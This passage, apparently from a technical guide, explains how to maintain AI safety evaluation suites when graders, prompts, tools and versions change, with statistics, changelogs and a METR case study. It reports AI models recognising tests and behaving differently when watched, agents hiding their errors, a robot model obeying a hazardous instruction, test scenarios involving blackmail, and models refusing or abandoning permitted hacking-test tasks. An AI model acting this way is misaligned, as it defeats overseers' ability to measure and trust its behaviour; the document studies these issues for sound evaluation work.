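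Each risk needs at least 30 or so harmful examples, for the same reason that a replacement test needs many known failures. The right mix of harmful and harmless examples depends on the purpose. In the worked example, labelling nearly four harmless responses for every harmful one gives the most precise estimate of the overall harmful rate, but a team worried about missed harm should label mostly harmful ones. Specificity will be lower on a set full of borderline cases than in normal use, so the correction formula needs a separate random sample of harmless responses.

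The labelled set should include responses from every model that the team wants to compare. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful responses that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how such differences in judge error can undermine the correction. On biology questions, one judge separated right from wrong answers much better for Qwen 2.5 than for Gemma 3. Its Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. In one of the paper's comparisons, a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence.

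The team should then regrade old responses under both graders. This requires all of the new grader's inputs, such as an agent's tool output as well as its final report. Running the old grader twice shows how many verdicts change by chance. The team should also separately count verdicts that the software can't read. NeMo Guard produced 625 of these in Yang, Huang and colleagues' test, and a program that treats unreadable verdicts as passes would record them as good results.

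Finally, a person should read responses on which the two graders disagree. Suppose the old grader in the worked example flagged everything that the new one flags. The graders disagree on 340 responses, and 100 of those are harmful. Someone who reads 50 of the 340 at random will find about 15 harmful responses that the new grader misses. Reading 50 random responses that the new grader passed would probably turn up one harmful response or none.

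Another model is a poor substitute for this reader. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that model-based evaluation adds uncertainty unless people or task results anchor it, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives examples of requests on which four judges nearly always agreed and were consistently wrong. Because graders can make the same mistake, reading their disagreements will not reveal harms that both miss. The labelled set is needed to find those harms, such as the 20 in this example.

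If the new grader passes these checks, the team should use it to regrade the stored responses of earlier models, so that old and new scores stay comparable.

### When a laxer grader is the right correction

Some graders flag far too many safe responses. In Yang, Huang and colleagues' test, PolyGuard flagged 69% of safe responses and 43% of unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 caught the same share of unsafe responses but flagged only 8% of safe ones. Replacing PolyGuard with Llama Guard 4 would greatly reduce the reported harmful rate and lose almost no sensitivity overall. The team would still have to check each risk separately, but a high catch rate on one risk doesn't show that a grader can tell unsafe responses from safe ones if it flags nearly every response for that risk. PolyGuard, for example, flagged about 99% of safe responses to some role-play requests.

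A laxer grader is also justified if the policy has changed and the team now accepts responses it used to count as harmful. In that case, the owner should change the definition in the intent record first and have people relabel the affected examples.

A team may accept a small loss of sensitivity when a grader raises so many false alarms that reviewers have begun to ignore it. More items can make up for the loss if the misses are random. To have a 90% chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time, a suite needs 24 independent items at a sensitivity of 0.95 and 32 at 0.70. But if the grader always passes one kind of harmful response, extra items will not help. For that kind of response, the team can keep the strict grader and have a person check its flags, which in the worked example means reading 668 of the 10,000 responses.

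## Changing prompts, tools and test environments

A team can check a new grader on stored responses, but an edit to the prompt, tools or test environment changes the responses, so the team has to run the models again. In the detection formula, a new grader changes s, while these edits change p, the rate at which the model misbehaves on the test. The edits can lower p without making the model safer in real use.

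### How a harmless-looking edit changes behaviour

In the invented evaluation of agents that hide their errors, two items include a user who mentions a deadline. Suppose a maintainer shortens every prompt and cuts the deadline as background detail, although it may have been the agent's main reason to hide the error. The two items still run, and the coverage table still lists them under "User mentions a deadline", but neither tests that condition any more.

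Rewording a test prompt matters most when the attack depends on its framing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that paraphrasing raised the success rate of attacks on the WildGuard benchmark but not on HarmBench. The WildGuard prompts wrap the harmful request in a long, manipulative framing, which a paraphrase changes. The paraphrases exposed more harm in that experiment, but an edit could just as easily remove the part of the framing that made an attack succeed.

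A new system prompt can have a larger effect. In Anthropic's July tests, Opus 5's harmful rate was 3.66% through the API and 1.46% with the claude.ai system prompt. A team that switched its test from the API setting to the claude.ai prompt would see the rate fall by 60% with the same model, items and grader.

Token limits cut off long responses, so a session can end before the agent writes its report. The grader then finds no false statement and passes the item. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on five benchmarks with three prompt templates, allowing 64 tokens (word fragments) per answer. In eight of the 180 combinations, their software failed to read more than a tenth of the answers. All eight involved safety benchmarks and used either the template with an added system message or the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The limit may have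 cut off some of that reasoning before the model reached its answer.

The agent framework, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, also affects the model's behaviour. When a model writes text without calling a tool, one framework may end the session and another may tell the model to continue. If a tool fails in the sandbox, the situation the item needs may never arise. For example, an item that tests whether an agent hides its mistake after deleting customer accounts can't do so if the agent's script crashes before deleting any.

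### Two directions of error

A broken tool makes a model look incapable in a test of dangerous ability. For example, if the program for analysing compiled code doesn't start, the model solves fewer hacking tasks, and the team may conclude that the model can't write exploits. When the test is of behaviour, an artificial prompt makes the model look well behaved, because the model has no reason to misbehave or recognises that it is being tested.

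Both errors understate the risk. The first is easier to notice because evaluators are surprised when a new model solves fewer tasks than its predecessor, but not when it misbehaves less often.

The opposite errors also occur. A sandbox with the answer in a readable file makes a model look more capable than it is, and a prompt that practically orders the model to misbehave makes it look more dangerous than it is. These errors produce flags, so people usually find them.

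Some test environments contain deliberate faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test called "Broken Search Tool" among its deception tests. Judging by the name, it checks whether the model admits that its search failed. If a maintainer repaired the tool, the test would have nothing to measure.

### The UK study of agent transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests to check whether it could trust the success rates. Nine models from two developers, labelled A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, had each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden string using a sandboxed Linux computer and five tools, one of which submitted answers. An attempt ended when the agent succeeded, filled its context window (the text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million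 tokens.

The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts. They then used software to measure transcript length, message types and tool calls. Finally, they searched for key phrases and had another model, GPT-4.1, label individual messages in some of the transcripts.

B4 had the most serious problem. About 30% of its transcripts were some 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It typically submitted these as answers, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In the success rate, all of these refusals had counted as failures to solve the task. Three other models, A1, B2 and B3, started some tasks and then gave up. They said the task was impossible, asked for help or wrote instructions for the user.

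The tools seem to have worked, since every model called each of them at least once and very few calls had formatting errors. But B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, when a model that followed the framework's instructions would do so in almost all of them. Each time they didn't, the framework sent a message telling them to continue, and these extra messages cluttered the context window. Developer A's reasoning models also hardly used reasoning, although the researchers had set it to "high".

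The refusals distort the results more if they fall on the same tasks every time than if they are spread across tasks. The institute reports the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 89% chance of doing so. If it refuses three of the ten attempts, that falls to 79%. But if it always refuses the same tasks, the test provides no information about its ability on them. B4 may be closer to the second case, because it hardly used its main tools on seven of the ten unsolved tasks that the researchers plotted.

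The institute did not rerun the tests with these problems fixed, so nobody knows how many more tasks B4 could have solved. It also only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels. GPT-4.1 flagged almost no problems in the newest models, A4 and B5, but the phrase search found a refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. The institute recommends checking results by more than one method.

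### Experiments on wording and inference software

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* measured the effect of wording on 370 harmful requests. Five models, all now old, received each request in its original English, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of both languages and as an indirect question. The average rate of harmful responses was between 8% and 13% for every form, but results for individual requests were much less stable. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other form.

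Testing only one wording can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful rate was 14.9% with the original prompts and 7.8% in Chinese, so a team that had translated its suite would have seen the rate fall by almost half. Yet 27.8% of the requests produced harm in at least one of the five forms. Chance does not seem to explain such differences, because no safe request became unsafe when the researchers sent the original prompts five times to two of the other models.

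Results can also change when the model and the prompts stay the same. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on several inference engines, the programs that execute a trained model. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 solved 78.5% of a set of maths problems on the reference engine and 61.9% on Ollama. Two hidden defaults explained much of the gap. Ollama penalised repeated words, and switching this off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra token to the start of each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points.

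On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on the same model varied by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine. Pape and colleagues also warn that a model can get the same score on two engines while answering different questions correctly.

Other software changes have little effect. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) studied a technique that speeds up a model by letting a smaller one draft its text, and found no detectable effect on safety. In 25 of the 27 main comparisons, the data ruled out a difference of more than three percentage points. A team would struggle to guess from a description of the software which changes are safe, so it has to test each one.

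### Edits that give the test away

An edit can also make it easier for a model to recognise a test. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that the model had often said it was being tested. Because the suite contained many similar variants of three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the rest as tests without saying so. Maintainers often enlarge a suite by writing variants from one template, and every new item may contain the same clue that it is a test.

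*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read transcripts of both kinds and answered questions such as whether the user had a genuine need. The chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best. Stronger models have come out since, so current ones can probably do this better.

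These figures come from asking models whether they are being tested, so they don't show how often models suspect a test unprompted. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, models suspected a test in 19% of the hazardous episodes with visible reasoning when they responded only once, but in 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the gap suggests that a new agent framework can change how often a model suspects a test.

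Models can suspect they are being tested without saying so, so the rate of voiced suspicion is only a lower bound on their awareness. Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reported voiced suspicion in about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from an automated assessment. *SayDo* found none in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models. But Anthropic's audit of the closely related Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internals and found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced its choices in 43% of transcripts. *SayDo* and the audit used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a team that only searches the visible reasoning could miss most of the awareness.

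The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the robot episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, because the most obvious tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. An Anthropic experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence, because it altered the model's internal activity without changing the scenarios. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), suppressing the model's awareness made misaligned actions more likely in some cases.

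However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which voicing awareness of being tested had little effect on reasoning models. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. Awareness can even encourage misbehaviour. In one robot episode, the model noticed that it was in a simulation, guessed that it was expected to obey, and carried out a hazardous instruction to pour a liquid.

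Even so, developers take the problem seriously. In September, OpenAI added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card saying that readers should consider its findings on evaluation awareness when interpreting the absence of observed failures.

The effect on coverage could be substantial. Suppose a model hides its errors in 10% of runs when it treats the situation as real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises the old prompt as a test in 20% of runs and the new one in 60%, the average rate of hidden errors falls from 8.4% to 5.2%. With 24 independent items and a grader that catches 90% of cases, the chance of detecting the behaviour at least once falls from 85% to 68%.

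### Comparing the two versions item by item

To find out what an edit did, a team should run the same model on both versions and compare the results for each item. In a suite of 300 items, for example, the model might give 24 harmful responses with the old prompt and 21 with the new one, which looks like a trivial change.

| | New prompt: harmful | New prompt: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
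| Old prompt: harmful | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Old prompt: harmless | 12 | 264 | 276 |
| Total | 21 | 279 | 300 |

Under the new prompt, 27 items had a different result, but the total number of harmful responses fell by only three because 15 disappeared and 12 new ones appeared.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only these 27 items. If the edit had no overall effect, each changed item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would then occur about 70% of the time (p = 0.70), so the results provide no evidence of a change in the suite as a whole.

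Now suppose that 11 of the 15 losses are in one risk category, fraud, which has no gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, all 11 changes would go the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)^11, or about 0.001. The other categories together have four losses and 12 gains. The new prompt has probably stopped eliciting most of the fraud, and extra harmful responses in other categories have hidden the drop.

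When many items have changed, a team can use the approximation (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of losses and c the number of gains. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the whole suite in the example, the value is 0.33, which is not significant. The exact coin-toss test is safer when few items have changed.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend the exact test for checking whether a faster version of a model has lost accuracy. They calculate that treating the two scores as independent would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so teams would dismiss real changes as noise. They use a one-sided test because they look only for losses. A team editing a suite should use the two-sided test, since an unexpected rise in harmful responses also needs an explanation.

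They also advise removing items whose results are unlikely to change, because running them uses resources without improving the test. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it would remove the regression items from a safety suite.

The test needs a result for every item. Fan and colleagues kept only totals, so nobody can apply the test to their data. The test also needs some harmful responses, so at least one of the models compared should give them fairly often.

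### Separating noise from change

Some results change even when nobody edits the suite. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) ran the same models twice on the same prompts, with settings that should remove randomness, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts still changed. In a suite of 300 items, that would be 3 to 13 items. With ordinary random sampling, many more verdicts can change. If a model responds harmfully to an item 30% of the time, two runs of that item will disagree 42% of the time.

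A team should therefore run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one. If two runs of the old prompt also differ on 27 items, the 27 changes in the example are within normal variation between runs. McNemar's test already allows for noise that is equally likely to go either way, but it can't identify which items the edit affected.

Repeated runs can show whether a prompt edit affected an item. If an item produces harm in eight of ten runs under the old prompt and one of ten under the new one, the edit has almost certainly affected it. A change from five to four could easily be chance. The team should rerun both versions on every item in the suspicious category, not only on the items it lost. The lost items are ones that happened to produce harm the first time, so some of them would pass a second run even under the old prompt.

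McNemar's test, like the detection formula, assumes that items are independent. Counting repeated runs or items from a shared template as separate items would therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is. If all 11 lost fraud items are versions of one scenario, the true p-value is higher than 0.001.

Searching many categories also makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level has up to a 64% chance of at least one. The simplest correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of categories. With 20 categories, the fraud result would then have a p-value of 0.02, which is still fairly convincing. With 60, it would be 0.06, and the team would need more data.

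This correction also makes real losses harder to find. With 20 categories, a category that lost nine items and gained none would no longer show a significant change. Before the comparison, the team should therefore write down the few categories the edit is most likely to affect, and test those separately. If any other category gives a surprising result, the team can rerun it with fresh samples. A category with only three items can never show a significant change, so someone has to read its transcripts.

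### Checks before merging an edit

The reviewer first compares the edit with the features listed in the intent record as ones that must survive, which doesn't require running a model. The reviewer should read the complete text that reaches the model, since it can differ from the text in the suite's files, as Ollama's extra token shows. The reviewer should also check the system prompt, token limits, reasoning mode, tool versions and inference engine. If several of these have changed, making each change in a separate edit makes it possible to tell which one caused a difference.

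Next, the team confirms that the task still works. For a test of ability, a person or a script with a known solution should complete the task in the new environment, using the same tools and limits as the model. For a test of behaviour, the team should also confirm that the model has a chance to misbehave. In the invented evaluation, the team would count how often the agent makes the planted error and sees it in the tool output. The team can also run a script that makes the error and then writes a false report, to check that the session lasts long enough for the grader to flag the report.

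The team then runs both versions on the same models and saves every response. It should compare scores, refusals, empty or unreadable answers, sessions that hit a limit, failed tool calls and the use of reasoning. A count of messages and tool calls would have made B4's endless refusals obvious. For tests of behaviour, the team can also usefully compare how easily models recognise each version as a test. The tool from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues works with any test built in Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework.

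Somebody also has to read transcripts, starting with every item whose result changed. They should also read a random sample of unchanged passes, because an item that never worked properly passes under both versions. If a reader finds no faults in 30 random passes, the true share of faulty ones could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. A model can help, though a person should check a sample of its labels. The UK institute paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 search 90 long transcripts for one type of statement.

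An edit that elicits less harm may still be sound, because the old prompt may have pushed the model so hard that its behaviour had little to do with real use. Refusing all edits would also be a mistake, since old prompts can become easier to recognise as tests as models improve. Sonnet 4.5's suspicions that it was being tested led Anthropic to conclude that more realistic scenarios were urgently needed. To decide whether a loss is acceptable, the owner should read the lost cases and check whether each followed the path to harm in the intent record. If the 11 fraud cases did, the team should restore the missing context or keep the old fraud prompts alongside the new ones.

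## Versioning a suite and reporting its changes

Once an edit is accepted into the suite, anyone who reads later scores needs to know about it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. If the set changed between the two models, some of the improvement may come from the edit. A version number shows readers that the suite changed, but not whether it now detects less.

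### The scheme used by Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 tests for the Inspect framework. Under its *Task Versioning* rules, each test has a version made of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Maintainers raise the number when an edit could change a model's results. Examples are fixing a bug that affects results and changing the scoring logic, the dataset, the prompt, or a parameter that influences the model's behaviour.

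They raise the letter, called X, when an edit could break the commands people use to run the test. Renaming an argument from "max_toks" to "max_tokens" counts, because commands that use the old name stop working. Adding an option to shuffle the items also counts, because older versions of the test don't accept it.

Every new test starts at version 1-A, and neither the number nor the letter is ever reset or lowered. A scoring change raises the number, so a test at 1-C becomes 2-C. If the same edit also renames an argument, the letter advances too, and the test becomes 2-D. Related tests share a changelog, and their versions change together. For example, the FORTRESS evaluation has an adversarial test and a benign one, so an edit that raises the benign test's number also raises the adversarial test's number.

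The collection as a whole has a separate version number. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* adopts semantic versioning, a common software convention that uses three numbers. Maintainers raise the first when they remove a test or make another breaking change, the second when they add a test or feature, and the third when they fix a bug. A grader repair counts as a bug fix, so it raises only the third number, which users of ordinary software can usually ignore. A team that installs such updates automatically could get a changed grader without noticing, unless it also watches N.

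The contributor writes a changelog fragment for every change that affects users. The fragment is a small file with the test's name, its new version if the version changed, and a short description of the change. A program collects the fragments into one changelog at each release.

Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to run an older version of a test. The user installs the release that contains it or, if that version was never released, finds the edit that introduced the next version and installs the code from just before that edit. They then check the installed test's version number. The current versioning scheme dates from 18 February 2026, so to find earlier versions, users have to search the code for old labels such as "2.0.1".

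If N differs between two runs, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests either running the old models on the new version ("backfill") or running the new model on the old version ("freeze"). Backfilling requires one run for every old model. Freezing takes less compute, but it brings back any fault that the edit fixed.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the repository's first eight months, when it had about 70 tests. Volunteers rebuilt tests from published papers, ran leading models on part of each test and checked that the results were within 5% of the originals. Larger gaps were fairly common because papers often left out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Somebody had to repeat these manual checks after every update.

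A 5% margin is reasonable for catching a badly broken test, but it is far too wide to detect lost coverage. In the opening example of a 1,200-item suite, all 60 items on the harmful tendency could stop working and the pass rate would move by only about 0.2 points. Volunteers often ran just 10–20% of the items to save money, so a test's only item for a rare condition would have a 10–20% chance of being in the sample. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss rare but important cases.

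### Three changelog entries

MLE-Bench, which sets AI agents machine-learning competitions, moved to version 3-A on 19 February 2026. According to the entry for that version, the test now skips a competition about right whales because the competition is unavailable. Because the competition is named in the entry, readers can check whether another one tests similar skills. But if the competition was already unavailable, the suite lost that coverage when the data disappeared, before the maintainers recorded the change. Someone with an older score can't tell from the entry whether that score included the competition.

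A week later, the test moved to 4-B. The maintainers raised the time limit for each item to six minutes, made processing power and memory configurable, and changed when the data downloads. The longer time limit is the clearest reason to raise N. It probably improved coverage, since an agent with more time is more likely to show what it can do. N therefore rose by the same amount, one, for a lost item and for a probable improvement in coverage.

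Because the hardware is configurable, two runs can now both have the label 4-B even though one agent had far more processing power. Inspect Evals tells users that results with the same N are comparable, but here they are comparable only if the hardware was also the same.

The version 2-B entry for StrongREJECT, which tests whether models give in to harmful requests, reads "Fix judge model resolution for grader role fallback." Apparently, the software could choose the wrong judge model when it fell back on a default. This fix may be the most important of the three changes for a safety team, but a reader can't tell which judge graded the earlier runs or whether the correct one is stricter.

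Rerunning a model can help show the direction of a change if the test is large enough. In an Inspect Evals example, GPT-4o beat the median human competitor in 59.1% of the MLE-Bench competitions on version 4-B and 45.5% on 3-A. The Inspect Evals guide describes the increase as expected because of the longer time limit. These percentages are consistent with 13 and 10 of 22 competitions. Even if the two runs differed on only three competitions, all in favor of 4-B, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.25, so chance could easily explain the gap.

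### What a useful entry would add

For an edit to a safety suite, the changelog entry should also name the risks affected, the expected direction of the change, the evidence and the reviewer. The invented evaluation of agents that hide their errors had 24 short tasks and needed only 18 to keep its chance of detection above 80%. An entry for retiring the other six might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
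|---|---|
| Version | 1-A to 2-A |
| Change | Retired six short tasks that differed from others mainly in company and table names. |
| Risks affected | An agent hides an error on a short task. No other row of the coverage table changes. |
| Expected direction | The chance of detection falls from 90% to 82%. The reported rate of hidden errors should stay about the same. |
| Evidence | Three models ran both versions, including one known to hide errors. Results for each item are in the archive. |
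| Reviewer | A named colleague from another team, who accepted the loss. |

Writing down the expected direction of the change before the comparison is particularly useful. If the maintainer expects no change in the reported rate and it falls by half, somebody has to explain why. Without a prediction, the team can easily accept the lower rate as the result of a cleaner test.

The reviewer can find the affected risks in the intent record and the coverage table, so a complete entry shouldn't take long to write. Small edits need less detail. For a spelling correction in a comment that no model or grader reads, "no effect on results" is enough.

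### Pinning everything that affects a result

A version is reproducible only if the team fixes, or "pins", every component that can change a result. Otherwise, the same version number can refer to different tests.

| Component | What to pin or record |
|---|---|
| Items | A stored copy of each item, with a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does |
| Prompts | The full text that reaches the model, including the system prompt |
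| Grader | The rubric, the threshold, and the judge's prompt, settings and dated version |
| Tools and environment | The sandbox, tool versions, hardware, and limits on time and tokens |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning mode and number of runs |
| Tested model | The dated version, provider, inference engine and any active safeguards |
| Aggregation code | How runs combine into a result, and how unreadable answers count |

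Since a suite contains many evaluations, it also needs a file that lists the exact version of each one and has its own version number. If someone removes an evaluation, a comparison of the old and new files will show the missing line.

Much of this table agrees with *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. The guide recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact state of the code and all relevant settings. It also recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, because a summary score is not enough on its own.

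A link to a public dataset is a poor substitute for a stored copy. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources to test whether software can detect malicious "skills", packages of instructions that people install for AI agents. They recorded the revision of each source and hashed the contents. But the public releases of two sources contained only labels and other information about the malicious skills, not the files. Wang and colleagues recovered 236 files from old copies that the original researchers supplied.

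A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model, so the team should save the responses as well as the settings. The Network points out that even with everything pinned, a rerun may give slightly different answers, partly because of how the provider groups requests.

### Bridging runs and anchor items

In a bridging run, the team tests the same models on the old and new versions, so that any systematic difference in a model's results comes from the edit. Anchor items are those that appear in both versions. Exam boards use them to make scores from two forms of an exam comparable, a process called equating. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on the shared questions, they are probably stronger, whereas a gain only on the new questions probably means the new form is easier.

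Suppose a suite has 500 items. The team keeps 300 as anchors and replaces 200. It tested the old model before the edit and tests the new model afterwards. The table shows the number of harmful responses, and the middle row is the bridging run:

| | 300 anchors | 200 other items | All 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old version | 24 | 36 | 60 (12%) |
| Old model, new version | 24 | 6 | 30 (6%) |
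| New model, new version | 30 | 10 | 40 (8%) |

If the team published only the first and last rows, the harmful rate would appear to fall from 12% to 8%. The bridging run shows that the edit alone cut the old model's rate from 12% to 6%. On the edited version, the new model does slightly worse than the old one, at 8%. That gap could be chance, but the results don't support the claim that the new model is safer.

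The anchors also show an increase, from 24 harmful responses with the old model to 30 with the new one, so they are useful when the old model is no longer available for a bridging run. But they can't show how the edit changed coverage. The old model gave 36 harmful responses to the 200 old items and six to their replacements, so a reviewer should read those 36 responses to identify which risks they involved. If all 36 concerned fraud and none of the anchors did, the suite may no longer detect fraud, even though the anchors work perfectly.

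Anchors should therefore come from every row of the coverage table, and the bridging run should include a model that fails the old version.

Anchors stay in use longer than other items, so they are more likely to leak into training data. Suppose the new model trains on 120 of the 300 anchors and learns the right reply to each. If its failures were spread evenly across the anchors, it would now give 18 harmful responses instead of 30. Its rate would be 6%, below the old model's 8%, so it would wrongly appear safer. To check for this, the team can write fresh versions of some anchors and see whether the new model does much worse on them.

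Anchors can also become outdated. A model may refuse to help attack an old program because nobody uses that program any more, or it may recognise a scenario that has appeared in many published tests. Exam boards usually stop using an anchor for equating if its difficulty changes much more than the other anchors' difficulty does. A safety team can do the same but should keep the anchor in the suite as a regression item.

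Errors also accumulate when a team links many versions in a row. If each link has an independent standard error of one point, a comparison across four links has a standard error of two points. Rerunning an old model on the latest version avoids this.

### METR's revision of its task suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of revising its suite. The suite estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR generally changed or removed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat.

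These figures imply that 102 tasks stayed the same, which is 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one. METR published the data for both versions, so outsiders could use these tasks as anchors.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from the original version. Others were no longer publicly available, needed major changes to the software or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The results for models with both estimates included these:

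| Model | Old estimate, in minutes | New estimate, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single factor converts the old estimates into the new ones. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old version and 1.5 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate with Opus 4.5's new one would give a ratio of 2.3.

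The estimated trend also became steeper, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days according to the old version and every 131 days according to the new one. METR describes this as about 20% faster progress. The doubling time is about 21% shorter, so the growth rate is about 26% higher.

METR says that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak reassurance. One of the GPT-4 estimates falls just outside its old interval. The intervals are also very wide, partly because they allow for a completely new set of tasks, even though, as METR points out, the two versions share many tasks.

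METR had also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect. To separate the effect of this move from that of the new tasks, it ran some models on both programs. These are the results for o3, in minutes:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the estimate with either program. Switching programs had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the task set. METR concludes that the switch explains a relatively small share of the changes overall. However, GPT-4o's estimate on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, and paired tests found that both GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on those tasks with Vivaria.

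METR thinks the new tasks probably differ in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend. It attributes this to having no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, but considers the change worthwhile because the new suite is better overall. With an intent record describing the mix of tasks it wanted, METR could have checked the additions against that mix.

### Frozen snapshots and evolving suites

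A team can avoid most of these problems by freezing its suite, which keeps scores comparable and requires no bridging runs. But a frozen suite keeps its mistakes, and it continues to saturate, leak and age. Saturation can happen quickly. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even its expanded suite was nearly saturated.

The main burden of an evolving suite is the extra runs. A team that revises its suite four times a year and wants to keep comparing ten old models needs 40 extra runs a year. If it bridges each revision by rerunning three well-chosen models, it needs 12, but it will know less about how the revision affected the other seven. Eventually some old models will be unavailable, and their scores will remain on the old version. On its public dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR handles this by keeping the original estimates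 available separately from the revised ones.

Publishing the suite would let outsiders do some of this work. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) argues that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on. But publishing the items makes leaks more likely, which is especially harmful for anchors.

For most safety teams, the best compromise is to freeze a set of anchors and revise the rest of the suite as models and harms change. They should keep at least some of the anchors private and save a complete copy of every version used for a release decision.

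### What outsiders learn about changes

Public reports rarely contain enough information to rerun a test, let alone track changes to it. *Evaluation Cards* collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Both the developer and an outside group had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outside groups supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

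The typical benchmark had information for only three of the 28 fields in the project's format. The real gap may be smaller, because the project had found detailed documentation for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and papers it did not process may contain some of the missing information. Nobody had filled in the field that records whether a benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or superseded. The format is new and relies on developers to fill in this field voluntarily, so the blanks are weak evidence of whether developers would disclose such changes if asked.

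The project also found that 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, but the organisations may also have used different versions or settings.

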